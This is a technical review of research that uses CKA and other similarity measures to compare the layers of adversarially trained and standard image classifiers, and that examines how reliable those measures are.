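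The direct comparison of a robust and a standard network of identical design gave low similarity scores at almost every depth. However, the blocks of separately trained standard networks do not match one another either. A WRN-28-10 is wide enough to have such a block, so some of the mismatch would probably appear without any adversarial training.

Cianfarani and colleagues compared networks of all widths from 1 to 10 at twelve convolutional layers, which provides a partial control for chance differences between networks. Standard networks resembled one another in their deeper layers but differed in the early ones. Robust networks showed the opposite pattern, with similar early layers and large differences in the last stage. Because the deep layers of standard networks are fairly similar across widths, their mismatch with robust networks is unlikely to be due only to chance. Adversarial training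 also seems to constrain the early layers more than standard training does.

The effect grows with the perturbation budget. The group trained networks of widths 1, 4 and 8 with ε of 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The block was still visible at 2/255, but it faded and then disappeared as ε rose, while the rest of the map became brighter. Width made little difference. The block was slightly clearer in wider networks at small budgets, but this difference mostly disappeared at larger ones.

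### Are the layers less specialised?

Cianfarani and colleagues concluded that the layers of robust networks are less specialised. They argued that a larger ε makes the task harder, so a network of fixed size has less capacity relative to what it must learn, and they took the high similarity between its layers as a sign of this. They suggested that training should push layers to differ more.

This partly fits the earlier work, because if a block appears when a network is large for its task, making the task harder should remove it. But the argument also depends on treating high similarity between distant layers as a sign of too little capacity, whereas in standard networks high similarity within a block occurred when the network had excess capacity. High similarity cannot support both conclusions without further evidence.

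The group's accuracy figures for ε = 8/255 allow a rough test:

| Width of WRN-28 | Standard: clean test accuracy | Robust: clean test accuracy | Robust: attacked training images | Robust: attacked test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2% | 82.4% | 50.9% | 42.9% |
| 4 | 94.3% | 85.5% | 89.6% | 44.1% |
| 8 | 94.5% | 86.9% | 98.2% | 47.2% |

The narrowest robust network lacks capacity, since it misclassifies almost half of the attacked images it trained on. The widest has roughly 64 times as many weights and classifies nearly all of its attacked training images correctly. If long-range similarity reflected a shortage of capacity, it should be considerably lower in the widest network, but the two heat maps look much the same. The widest network may still lack the capacity to *generalise*, since its robust accuracy on new images is only 47.2%, but its heat map doesn't show that the cause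 is capacity rather than, for example, too little data.

High similarity between distant layers can also arise when every layer does a different job. Suppose a residual network starts with one feature, and each of the next ten residual units (a few operations plus the shortcut around them) adds one new feature, uncorrelated with all the others, while the shortcuts carry the existing features along unchanged. If each new feature has a fraction r of the variance of the original one, the decomposition of CKA by principal components gives the similarity between the start and the end as

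$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+10\,r^2}}$$

CKA is 0.30 when the new features are as strong as the original (r = 1), 0.78 when they have half its amplitude (r = 1/4), and 0.94 when they have a third of its amplitude (r = 1/9). In all three cases, the last layer holds the same eleven features, each unit has contributed one of them, and only their relative strength differs.

Adversarial training could plausibly cause such a change. It discourages a network from amplifying small differences between inputs, so each unit may add less to what the shortcut carries. It may also strengthen a coarse image property, such as overall brightness, which then passes through every layer. The SVCCA result is some evidence against explanations based only on strength, although SVCCA still selects components by strength.

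A third possibility is that robust networks form looser clusters of same-class images in their last layers because they make more mistakes on clean images. Tight clusters make the last layers of an accurate classifier unlike its early ones, so looser clusters could make a robust network's last layers more like its first. Cianfarani and colleagues tested a related idea by measuring how much of CKA came from pairs of images in the same class. They expected a smaller share in robust networks and found it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, but on ImageWoof the share was much larger, so looser clusters cannot be the general explanation.

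CKA has shown similar limits in other kinds of network. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) followed individual features through 12 layers and 120 epochs of training. CKA captured the general trend but missed the different paths that individual features took, and two layers can have a high CKA while encoding different features. Linear probes and layer deletion would be better tests of specialisation. If the layers of a robust network were redundant, probe accuracy would level off over long stretches of layers, and deleting layers would barely reduce performance. On their own, the heat maps show only that the strongest directions of variation are more widely shared between layers in robust networks.

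### A study that found the opposite

In the same year, a smaller study, *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), reported *lower* similarity between early and late layers in a robust network than in a standard one. The study mainly examined spatial frequencies. Low frequencies hold an image's broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies hold its fine detail. The researchers trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255 and compared it with a standard ResNet-20.

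The robust network relied more on low frequencies, and its first-layer filters were smoother. The ratio of the constant part of the first layer's activations to everything else rose from about 1 to 2.03 during standard training and to 6.36 during adversarial training. When the group kept only the lowest frequencies in the images, a 16-by-16 patch of the 32-by-32 frequency map, the robust network's clean accuracy dropped only from 76.7% to 74.2%, and its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 43.1% to 46.1%. These results support the idea that a coarse component becomes stronger in robust networks, at least in the first layer.

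Huang and colleagues' CKA maps seem to contradict those of Cianfarani and colleagues. Similarity between shallow and deep layers was high in the standard ResNet-20 and low in the robust one. Huang and colleagues took this to mean that the standard network extracts complex information early, while the robust one continues to extract simple features for longer, which might explain the robust network's lower clean accuracy. Three differences between the studies could explain the contradiction.

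Huang and colleagues fed the networks images attacked with 20-step PGD, not ordinary images. This probably matters little for the robust network, because attacks hardly change its representations until the last few layers (see the next section). It matters more for the standard network, where attacked images produce a much stronger block structure even when the network is narrow. The attack may therefore have made the standard ResNet-20 look more uniform than it would on ordinary images. That would explain the high similarity between layers in the standard network, but not the low similarity in the robust one.

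Huang and colleagues included only convolutional and fully connected layers. This lowers the similarity scores because it leaves out the representations taken just after a shortcut rejoins the main path, which resemble one another most. But they used the same kinds of layers for both ResNet-20 networks, so this choice cannot explain on its own why the two networks differed.

**The architecture.** The best evidence comes from the study itself, which also compared four robust networks with each other:

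| Robust network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Similarity of shallow and deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 76.1% | 45.4% | Low |
| ResNet-20 | 76.7% | 43.1% | Low |
| MobileNet-V2 | 83.0% | 44.4% | High |
| WRN-34-10 | 85.9% | 44.5% | High |

All four networks had the same kind of adversarial training, yet their heat maps differed. The WRN-34-10 showed high similarity, as did the Wide ResNets of Cianfarani and colleagues. So architecture can reverse the result, and the two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Architecture is probably not the whole explanation, because Cianfarani and colleagues' narrowest network, WRN-28-1, has the same channel counts as a ResNet-20 and still showed long-range similarity. The architecture and the choice of layers may have acted together. Rerunning the ResNet-20 pair on clean images, with every layer included,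 would settle most of this.

The table also makes the capacity explanation less convincing. If that explanation were right, ResNet-20, the smallest of the four networks, should have shown the most similarity between layers, but it showed little. Huang and colleagues also associated high similarity with better clean accuracy. With only four networks of very different designs, this is weak evidence that similarity helps, but it is a reason to doubt that forcing layers to be less similar would improve robust training.

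### How the layers change during training

To see when each layer took its final form, Cianfarani and colleagues saved their networks after each of 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and compared each layer's representations of ordinary images with those at the end of training.

The first two stages of the WRN-28-10 were already very similar to their final state after about ten epochs of standard training, PGD training or TRADES. The one exception was the second stage at ε = 16/255, which took longer. This does not show, as the group concluded, that early layers play similar roles in robust and standard networks. Two networks can each settle quickly on different representations, and the direct comparison had shown little similarity between robust and standard networks even in the early layers.

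To test whether the early settling has practical consequences, the group froze the first stage of a WRN-28-5 at different points and continued training the rest. When they froze it after two epochs, the best robust accuracy was only about 43%. Freezing it later raised this figure, which levelled off at 46 to 47% from around epoch 20. The first stage thus has little left to learn after a fifth of the training, but it is not quite finished at epoch ten, when its CKA with the final state is already high. Small remaining differences in CKA can evidently correspond to a few points of robust accuracy.

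In standard training, the later layers changed little from one epoch to the next, but in PGD training their similarity between neighbouring epochs sometimes jumped sharply. After about epoch 30, the loss on attacked validation images began to rise while the training loss continued to fall, the usual sign of robust overfitting. From then on, the later layers moved away from their state at epoch 30, but they came to resemble their final state only near the end of training. The early layers showed no such change. Cianfarani and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting takes place mainly in the deeper layers.

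The timing of the jumps and the effect of network size both support the overfitting explanation. The narrowest network, which could not fit its attacked training images, was stable at every budget. But at high budgets the jumps also affected earlier layers and began too early in training for overfitting to have caused them. TRADES networks did not show this pattern, so a network can become robust without this kind of instability.

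Some of the jumps may have another cause. In a standard ResNet-110, Nguyen and colleagues found that the outline of the heat map barely changed after epoch 20 of 300, while the representations inside the block continued to change substantially, as did the images that dominated them. When one of those images temporarily lost its influence, similarity to the final network dropped. A sudden change in CKA may therefore come from a handful of images rather than from a change in how the layer treats most of the data. This is less likely in robust networks, where the block has faded, but it would be easy to check by recomputing the scores without the most extreme images.

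### Training only some of the layers

Freezing parts of a network gives more direct evidence about what those parts do. In *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) first trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10. They then reset one or more of its four stages to random weights and trained those stages adversarially while keeping the others frozen.

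Retraining only the first stage lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Retraining later stages did less harm, apparently because they could build on features from the frozen early stages. Retraining the second and third stages together worked best, giving higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarially training the whole network. A network can therefore become robust while its first and last stages keep their weights from standard training, so robustness does not require new representations at every depth, at least in such a network.

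In the same experiments, networks with only the first stage, the second stage or both retrained overfitted less than a fully retrained network, but they were also less accurate. Retraining the third and fourth stages together led to clear overfitting, while retraining the second and third gave a fairly stable result. This agrees with the finding that the deeper layers drift during PGD training, and it is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled which layers could change.

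They then built a training method, CURE, that chooses individual weights instead of whole stages. For each weight w, it computes a score from the gradients of the loss on the clean image x and on its attacked version x + δ:

$$\mathrm{RGP}(w)=\alpha\left\lVert\frac{\partial L(\theta,x,y)}{\partial w}\right\rVert+(1-\alpha)\left\lVert\frac{\partial L(\theta,x+\delta,y)}{\partial w}\right\rVert$$

A high score means that changing the weight would strongly affect the loss on one or both versions. At each step, the method updates all weights except those with the lowest scores (the bottom 30% for ResNet-18). It also keeps a copy of the network whose weights are a slow running average, and penalises the main network when its predictions differ from the copy's.

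On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE reached 86.8% accuracy on clean images and 49.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.4% and 48.4% for TRADES. With PreActResNet-18, a related architecture, ordinary adversarial training lost 5.8 points of AutoAttack accuracy between its best and last epochs, while CURE lost none. On the larger WRN-34-10, however, CURE reached 52.1% under AutoAttack, slightly below TRADES at 53.0%.

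Selective updating does not explain all of this. When Gowda and colleagues used the selection rule without the averaged copy, AutoAttack accuracy was 49.1% and clean accuracy was 81.3%. With the averaged copy but without the selection rule, the figures were 47.4% and 83.3%. The large gain in clean accuracy appeared only when they combined the two. The experiments with whole stages are therefore better evidence of what layers do than the success of the finished method.

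### Robust vision transformers

All the networks so far are convolutional. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts an image into patches and passes them through a stack of blocks with identical designs. Each block contains an attention step, in which the patches exchange information. (These blocks are part of the architecture and have nothing to do with the block structure in a heat map.)

High similarity between distant layers is weaker evidence of an effect of adversarial training in transformers, because standard transformers already show it. Raghu and colleagues found in 2021 that the layers of a standard ViT are much more alike than those of a ResNet, as described in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025). The skip connections around every step probably contribute to this. Similarity scores can also be high when individual activations hardly correspond. In a small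 ViT trained without labels, *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.58 between the input to the first block and the final layer, although the correlation between matching activations was only 0.05. Attributing high similarity between a robust ViT's layers to adversarial training therefore requires a comparison with a standard ViT.

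*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the image network of standard CLIP with two versions trained further on adversarial examples, by methods called TeCoA and FARE. CLIP learns from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar representations. Both adversarially trained versions started from standard CLIP's weights and trained for only two epochs on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Different random starting weights therefore cannot explain any mismatch, as they could in the earlier comparisons.

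The first block of the robust versions had little similarity to any of the standard blocks examined. The early blocks of standard CLIP were most similar to the third through sixth blocks of the robust versions. Nie and colleagues interpret this as a delay, in which the robust network uses its first block for something else and extracts ordinary low-level features a few blocks later. This pattern differs from the general spread of similarity in Wide ResNets and cannot be seen in a heat map of a single network.

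They also found that the layer that turns patches into activations in FARE had become a low-pass filter, which weakens fine detail and strengthens coarse structure, much as Huang and colleagues had found in ResNet-20. The output of the first block's attention step hardly varied with the image. Its output for a plain white picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its outputs for 500 random pictures, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP. This similarity does not by itself explain the low CKA, because centring removes whatever is common to all images and leaves only the small part of the output that still varies.

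To find out which layers make the network robust, the group started at the input and replaced the parts of standard CLIP one by one with those of FARE, a robust version. Replacing only the patch layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 55.0% on Caltech256, a collection of images of everyday objects. Replacing the first attention step as well raised it to 80.7%, and later layers added little. On a flower dataset that FARE had not trained on, both clean and robust accuracy gradually fell as the group replaced more of the deeper layers. As in the convolutional networks, adversarial training seems to overfit in the deeper layers.

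The robust accuracies look too high. Across 16 datasets, TeCoA's average accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 48.2% under attack, and a standard CLIP with only a fixed blur in front of it reached 57.5% on Caltech256. An attacker who takes the blur into account can put the change into broad patterns that survive it, so the attacks were probably weaker than they could have been. A weak attack that relies on fine detail would also exaggerate the importance of filtering in the first layers. The CKA results do not depend on the attacks used for evaluation, but the claim that robustness lies almost entirely in the first layers needs to be tested with attacks designed for each hybrid network. That claim also fits poorly with the ResNet-18 experiments, in which retraining the first stage alone made matters worse, although those experiments started from random weights and used a much smaller network.

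Another recent study suggests that how much training alters a network's representations depends on the kind of change made to the images. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use "adversarial" to mean training on blurred or noisy images, with no attacker choosing the changes. This training raised their best network's accuracy on heavily blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. They then measured how far blurring an image changed its features near the end of the network, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time. The features changed by almost the same amount before and after training. Cianfarani and colleagues likewise found that convolutional networks trained to withstand common corruptions differed less from standard ones than adversarially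 trained networks did. Gao and colleagues trained only briefly, on 10,000 images, so longer training on blur might have changed more. Still, improving on damaged images does not seem to require the large changes in representation that accompany training against an attacker.

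## Comparisons on attacked images and across types of attack

A researcher can also keep the network fixed and change the images. The network processes a set of clean images and their adversarial versions, and CKA compares the two sets of activations layer by layer, with each clean image matched to its adversarial version. A score near 1 means that the attack hardly changed how the images are arranged relative to one another in that layer. The score falls at the depth where the attack's effect becomes large.

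CKA reflects how the images are arranged relative to one another, not how far the attack moved each one. For example, a layer might have a single neuron that outputs 1 for horses and −1 for trucks. If an attack flips the sign of every output, the dot products between images stay the same, so CKA is 1 even though the network misclassifies every image. If the attack flips the sign for only half of the horses and half of the trucks, CKA is 0.

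Real attacks rarely swap classes so neatly. Suppose instead that a layer has one neuron per class and records only the network's decision, that its ten classes are equally common, and that changed decisions are spread evenly over the other nine classes. If a share q of the images keeps its predicted class under attack, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\left(\frac{q-0.1}{0.9}\right)^2$$

This gives 0.01 when every prediction changes and 0.20 when half of them do. A standard network should therefore score close to 0 at its output, and even a robust one should score well below 1. The intermediate layers are more informative, because the accuracy figures do not determine their scores.

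### Where the attack takes effect

Cianfarani and colleagues compared the representations of clean images with those of images attacked using 20-step PGD. In standard networks, the two were very similar in the early layers, for up to a third of the network on ImageNette and ImageWoof. Similarity then fell to nearly zero at the output. In robust networks, it stayed high until the last ten or so layers, out of about 80 in a WRN-28-10. This difference held across network widths, and three attacks of different strengths gave similar results.

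The group concluded that the early layers are robust to attacks even in standard networks. A simpler explanation is that the attack is small. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 64 levels, so a change of 8 levels amounts to less than 2% of their variance. CKA between the clean and attacked images would be close to 1 before they entered the network. The early layers must pass the perturbation on, or the later layers could not respond to it. It probably lies in low-variance directions, where it barely affects CKA, until later layers amplify it.

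Early layers can therefore matter for robustness even when their similarity is high. In Nie and colleagues' CLIP experiments, the first layers seemed to provide most of the robustness. It is also unclear which CLIP layers change most during adversarial training. Nie and colleagues found that the first block differed most from that of the original model. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) instead reports the sharpest fall in CKA in the middle blocks (layers 4 to 8), including for TeCoA, one of the two methods Nie and colleagues examined.

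### The same contrast without labels

Cianfarani and colleagues trained their networks on labelled images. In *contrastive learning*, a network learns without labels to represent two altered copies of the same picture, for example cropped or recoloured, alike and to keep different pictures apart. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) compared this method with ordinary supervised training and with supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to treat all pictures of a class as matches. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using five-step PGD at ε = 8/255 for the robust versions.

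For all three methods, clean and attacked representations differed strongly in standard networks, particularly near the output, but were very similar in robust ones. The one partial exception was adversarial contrastive learning without labels, where similarity dipped in the middle layers. When the researchers trained the whole network further on labelled adversarial examples, the dip shrank and the network became more robust. Larger perturbation budgets also made clean and attacked representations more similar, mostly in the later layers.

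Ghofrani and colleagues concluded that greater similarity between clean and attacked representations improves robustness. But in both experiments they changed the adversarial training, which could have raised similarity and robustness separately. The robust Wide ResNets of Cianfarani and colleagues are a counterexample, because the wider networks had higher robust accuracy even though their clean and attacked representations differed more.

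Ghofrani and colleagues also compared networks trained by different methods. Standard networks were similar to one another only in their lower layers, while robust networks were similar at more depths. They describe this as convergence towards a universal set of representations. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the comparison they highlight used attacked images. Attacks scatter the images in a standard network's later layers, so two standard networks could have low similarity scores on attacked images even if they represented ordinary ones alike.

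### How far the result follows from the training objective

Some similarity between clean and attacked representations is to be expected, because adversarial training rewards it, but how directly depends on the loss. Plain adversarial training uses only the attacked image and its label, and never compares the attacked image with the clean one. If the network classifies both correctly, their outputs must roughly agree, but the loss demands nothing more. TRADES does compare the two outputs. The contrastive method of Ghofrani and colleagues goes further and treats the clean image x and its attacked version x_adv as a matching pair:

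$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CL}}(x',x'')+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CL}}(x,x_{\mathrm{adv}})$$

Here x′ and x″ are the two altered copies, L_CL is the contrastive loss, and the researchers set α = β. High similarity near the output is largely what this network was trained to produce.

None of these losses applies directly to the middle layers, so a network could let the representations of clean and attacked images diverge there and bring them back together later. The dip after contrastive training suggests that this can happen to some extent. The losses therefore don't guarantee the high similarity found throughout supervised robust networks, but it is unsurprising, because a network that never amplifies the perturbation has no amplification to undo later.

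*Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (2021) added a loss that discourages the network from distinguishing clean from attacked images. This generally made the features of the two kinds of images more similar than standard adversarial training did, but the published comparison shows only five randomly chosen features.

More similarity is not always better, however. A network that gave every image the same representation would be perfectly stable and also useless. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, studied this problem by penalising the distance between the representation z of a clean image and the representation z′ of its attacked version. They split the penalty into two halves:

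$$\mathrm{Dist}(z',z)=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{Dist}(z',\mathrm{sg}(z))+\mathrm{Dist}(\mathrm{sg}(z'),z)\big]$$

The stop-gradient operation, sg, treats its argument as fixed. The first half of the penalty pulls the attacked representation towards the clean one, and the second half pulls the clean representation towards the attacked one, which may already be corrupted. With the full penalty, the gradients for closeness and classification pointed in opposing directions for more than 40% of the network's parameters. Minimising only the second half produced a strong conflict between these gradients, while minimising only the first half reduced it.

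Waseda and colleagues also found a difference between clean and attacked images that CKA can miss. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its mean and spread over the current batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different means and spreads, so they kept separate statistics for the two during training. On a WRN-34-10 trained with the closeness penalty on CIFAR-10, this change alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.2% to 47.3%. CKA is computed on centred activations, which removes any difference in means, so two sets of activations can have a CKA near 1 and still differ in a way that affects training.

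### Attacks that transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network, the source, often fools another, the target. This is called *transfer*. Cianfarani and colleagues measured transfer among six Wide ResNets, three robust and three standard, with widths 1, 5 and 10. The table gives each target's accuracy in percent, with its clean accuracy in the first row.

| Source of the attack | Robust, width 1 | Robust, width 5 | Robust, width 10 | Standard, width 1 | Standard, width 5 | Standard, width 10 |
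|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.4 | 86.0 | 87.6 | 91.2 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| Robust, width 1 | 38 | 67 | 71 | 59 | 68 | 69 |
| Robust, width 5 | 66 | 41 | 67 | 75 | 79 | 78 |
| Robust, width 10 | 64 | 63 | 43 | 73 | 79 | 79 |
| Standard, width 1 | 81 | 85 | 97 | 0 | 11 | 15 |
| Standard, width 5 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Standard, width 10 | 82 | 84 | 88 | 15 | 4 | 0 |

The 97 is probably a misprint, since that network classifies only 87.6% of clean images correctly.

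Attacks made on one standard network reduce the accuracy of other standard networks to 2–15%, while attacks made on robust networks leave it at 59–79%. To explain this weaker transfer, Cianfarani and colleagues gave the adversarial examples to both the network they were made on (the source) and the network being attacked (the target), then used CKA to compare the two networks' representations at each layer. When both networks had the same kind of training, similarity was generally high in the early layers and fell towards the end. Between a robust source and a standard target, it dropped right after the input layer. The group inferred that the perturbation distorts the standard network's representations very differently from the robust network's, which probably makes the attack ineffective.

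The table does not support this explanation. If high similarity in the early layers helped attacks to transfer, attacks made on one robust network should do much more damage to other robust networks than to standard ones. These attacks leave other robust networks at 63–71% accuracy, but those networks also start from a lower clean accuracy. Other robust networks lose 16 to 23 points from their clean accuracy (19 on average), and standard ones lose 16 to 32 (20 on average), so the attacks do about the same damage whether or not the early layers are similar.

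CKA also cannot explain why transfer depends on direction. Attacks made on standard networks lower the accuracy of robust ones by at most about 2 points, while attacks made on robust networks lower the accuracy of standard ones by about 20. But on any fixed set of images, CKA between two networks is the same in either order. Robust and standard networks also had low similarity on ordinary images, so the early drop is not specific to attacks. A better test would subtract each network's clean activations from its attacked ones and compare the resulting changes between networks.

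The 2019 account of robust and non-robust features fits the table better. An attack on a standard network can succeed by altering non-robust features, which a robust network mostly doesn't use. An attack on a robust network has to alter robust features to succeed. Both kinds of network use those features, so the attack should do some damage to both. It should damage a standard network less than an attack that also alters non-robust features.

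Research on sources with different degrees of robustness broadly supports this. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that transfer rises slightly when the source is a little robust, then falls as robustness increases. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found a much larger effect for attacks designed to produce a particular wrong class. They suggest that a strongly robust network does not use many of the features that standard networks rely on, so attacks made on it do not alter those features. They also found that making the source more robust improves transfer to robust targets, as the account would predict.

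In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation. They argue that adversarial training makes the source network's loss vary more smoothly, which helps attacks transfer, but also makes its gradients less similar to those of standard networks, which hinders transfer. The two explanations are compatible, since networks that rely on different features would probably also have different gradients.

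### Using CKA to predict transfer

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether CKA predicts how well attacks transfer among 20 standard convolutional networks. They averaged CKA over the layers of each pair and compared the result with the success rates of several kinds of attack. Some architectures showed a correlation, but it was neither strong nor consistent.

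They then trained a decision tree, a model that predicts through a series of yes-or-no questions, to estimate success rates. It did very well on two groups of attacks, including those that need no access to a network's internals. When they included all attacks, it did worse than always predicting the average success rate.

The tree's good results may have little to do with similarity. Its inputs also included the number of layers in each network, which could have helped it identify individual networks, and its test pairs came from the same 20 networks as its training pairs. If some networks are easier to fool than others, identifying the target network would be enough for a good prediction. Klause and Bunzel could not find a pattern in the tree that explained its accuracy.

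The success rates are also odd. Most types of transferred attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, while attacks on the network they were made for averaged 87%. Transferred attacks normally do worse, so the figures may include images that the target network would have misclassified even without the attack.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, nevertheless propose using CKA in safety testing. An organisation would test its network with attacks built against several other networks, some with high CKA similarity to its own and some with low, and estimate the overall risk from the results. Including dissimilar networks is sensible, because attacks from robust networks harm standard ones despite their low similarity. But the paper reports no experiment, and it relies on the January 2025 results to justify CKA as a guide. Until someone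 tests the method on networks that were not used to fit the estimate, CKA scores can be used to choose varied test cases but not to measure risk.

### Networks trained against different attacks

Adversarial training can use threat models other than ℓ∞. Cianfarani and colleagues trained a separate WRN-28-10 against each of five kinds of attack: ℓ∞, ℓ2, and the less common JPEG, Gabor and snow attacks. JPEG attacks add limited noise to the compressed form of the image instead of its pixels. Gabor attacks add striped textures and adjust their parameters to mislead the network. Snow attacks cover parts of the image with artificial snowfall, placed to cause errors.

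| Training attack | Budget | Clean test accuracy | Test accuracy under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9% | – |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 86.4% | 46.3% |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 86.5% | 45.8% |
| JPEG | 25 | 84.7% | 45.5% |
| Gabor | 75 | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| Snow | 2 | 90.2% | 67.4% |

The budgets use different units, so only the accuracies are comparable.

Clean and attacked representations were highly similar in every network except the one trained against Snow. That network classifies 67.4% of its attacked images correctly, compared with 46.3% for the ℓ∞ network, so more similarity again does not go with more robustness. The Snow network's similarity is probably lower because snow hides parts of the picture, which makes the clean and attacked images differ considerably before they reach the first layer.

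Cianfarani and colleagues then compared the networks with one another on ordinary images. The heat map comparing the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks looked almost the same as one comparing two networks trained against the same attack. The two threat models partly overlap, since an ℓ2 change of length 1 spread evenly over the image moves each pixel value by only about 4.6 levels, well within the ℓ∞ budget of 8. The two networks also have nearly equal clean and robust accuracies, so they were probably about equally hard to train.

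Networks trained against equally difficult attacks can still differ at some depths. The JPEG network also has similar accuracies, and it was closer to the ℓ∞ network than the Gabor and Snow networks were, but not as close as the ℓ2 network. The ℓ∞ and JPEG networks became less similar when the group changed the budget of only one of the two attacks, but kept most of their similarity when it changed both together. At high budgets, even networks trained against related attacks diverged, particularly in the deeper layers. The group suggests using such comparisons to choose budgets for a network that must resist several attacks at once, but did not train one this way.

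The less expected result was that the Snow network resembled the Gabor network more than it resembled any other network trained against a different attack, even though snowfall and striped textures look nothing alike. Cianfarani and colleagues see this as a previously unknown connection between the two threat models. The two networks may also be alike because both are closer to a standard network, since they lost the least clean accuracy and the Gabor attack barely lowers accuracy after training. Their comparison of final layers is evidence against this explanation, because even networks trained against weak Gabor or Snow attacks differed considerably from a standard network there. That comparison does not cover the earlier layers, where including a standard network would help to separate the two explanations.

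## Tests of the similarity measures themselves

The CKA studies led to three main claims about robust networks: distant layers of a robust network resemble one another, attacks leave the early layers almost unaffected, and robust and standard networks have little similarity at almost every depth. Each claim assumes that a CKA score reflects something important about a layer. Several groups have tested this assumption, mostly by changing a representation in a way whose importance they already knew and checking whether the score changed accordingly.

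### Deleting low-variance components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They tested the first requirement on BERT, a language model. They deleted the principal components of a layer, starting with the smallest, and used a linear probe to measure how well the remaining activations separated positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the similarity measure's score more than retraining BERT from a different random seed did.

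| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Projection-weighted CCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. Probe accuracy on the intact layer was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time the change in CKA was detectable, the probe had lost more than half of that advantage.

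This follows from the way CKA weights components. The CKA between a layer and a copy of it with some components deleted is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}$$

where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of component i. Suppose the eigenvalues of a 768-neuron layer fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Deleting all but the top ten components removes 59% of the variance, yet CKA is still 0.97.

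Projection-weighted CCA did best in this test but failed the second requirement. Ding and colleagues compared two copies of BERT trained from different seeds. By this measure, layer 7 of one copy was less similar to layer 7 of the other than to any layer of its own network. CKA did better on this comparison, and Procrustes came between the two.

The deletion test used only language models. For images, the group trained five ResNet-14 networks on CIFAR-10 and checked whether differences in similarity between layers matched differences in probe accuracy. CKA and Procrustes did about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.49 on one probing task and 0.37 and 0.36 on another. Across 100 ResNet-14 copies, neither measure could predict differences in accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with average correlations of 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes. These copies differed only in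 their random seed, so their accuracy gaps were probably much smaller than those produced by adversarial training.

The deletion result mainly casts doubt on the claim of long-range similarity, since CKA would still be high if two distant layers shared only their few strongest directions. The result also weakens the claim about early layers, because an attack may act mostly through small components. It does not weaken the finding of low similarity between robust and standard networks, because ignoring small components usually makes two layers look more alike.

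One objection is that a probe can detect information in a layer even if the network doesn't use it. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* makes this point and proposes disabling groups of neurons instead, to see whether the network's performance drops. Later layers may not have used some of the information that Ding and colleagues deleted, in which case CKA's insensitivity to its removal is not a flaw.

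### Moving a few images

CKA can also drop sharply when a layer has hardly changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took two identical copies of a centred representation X and moved a subset S of the images in one copy, all by the same distance and in the same direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the copies approaches

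$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}[\lVert x\rVert^2]}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

Here ρ is the share of images in S, and the middle factor compares the squared length of their average activation vector before the move with the average squared length over all images. The fraction under the root is the *participation ratio*, a rough count of the directions that carry most of the variance. The score falls because, after a large move, the Gram matrix of the changed copy depends almost entirely on which images moved. If S is one image out of 10,000, its activation vector has average length, and the layer has a participation ratio of 10, the limit is about 0.0003, even though the other 9,999 images have not moved.

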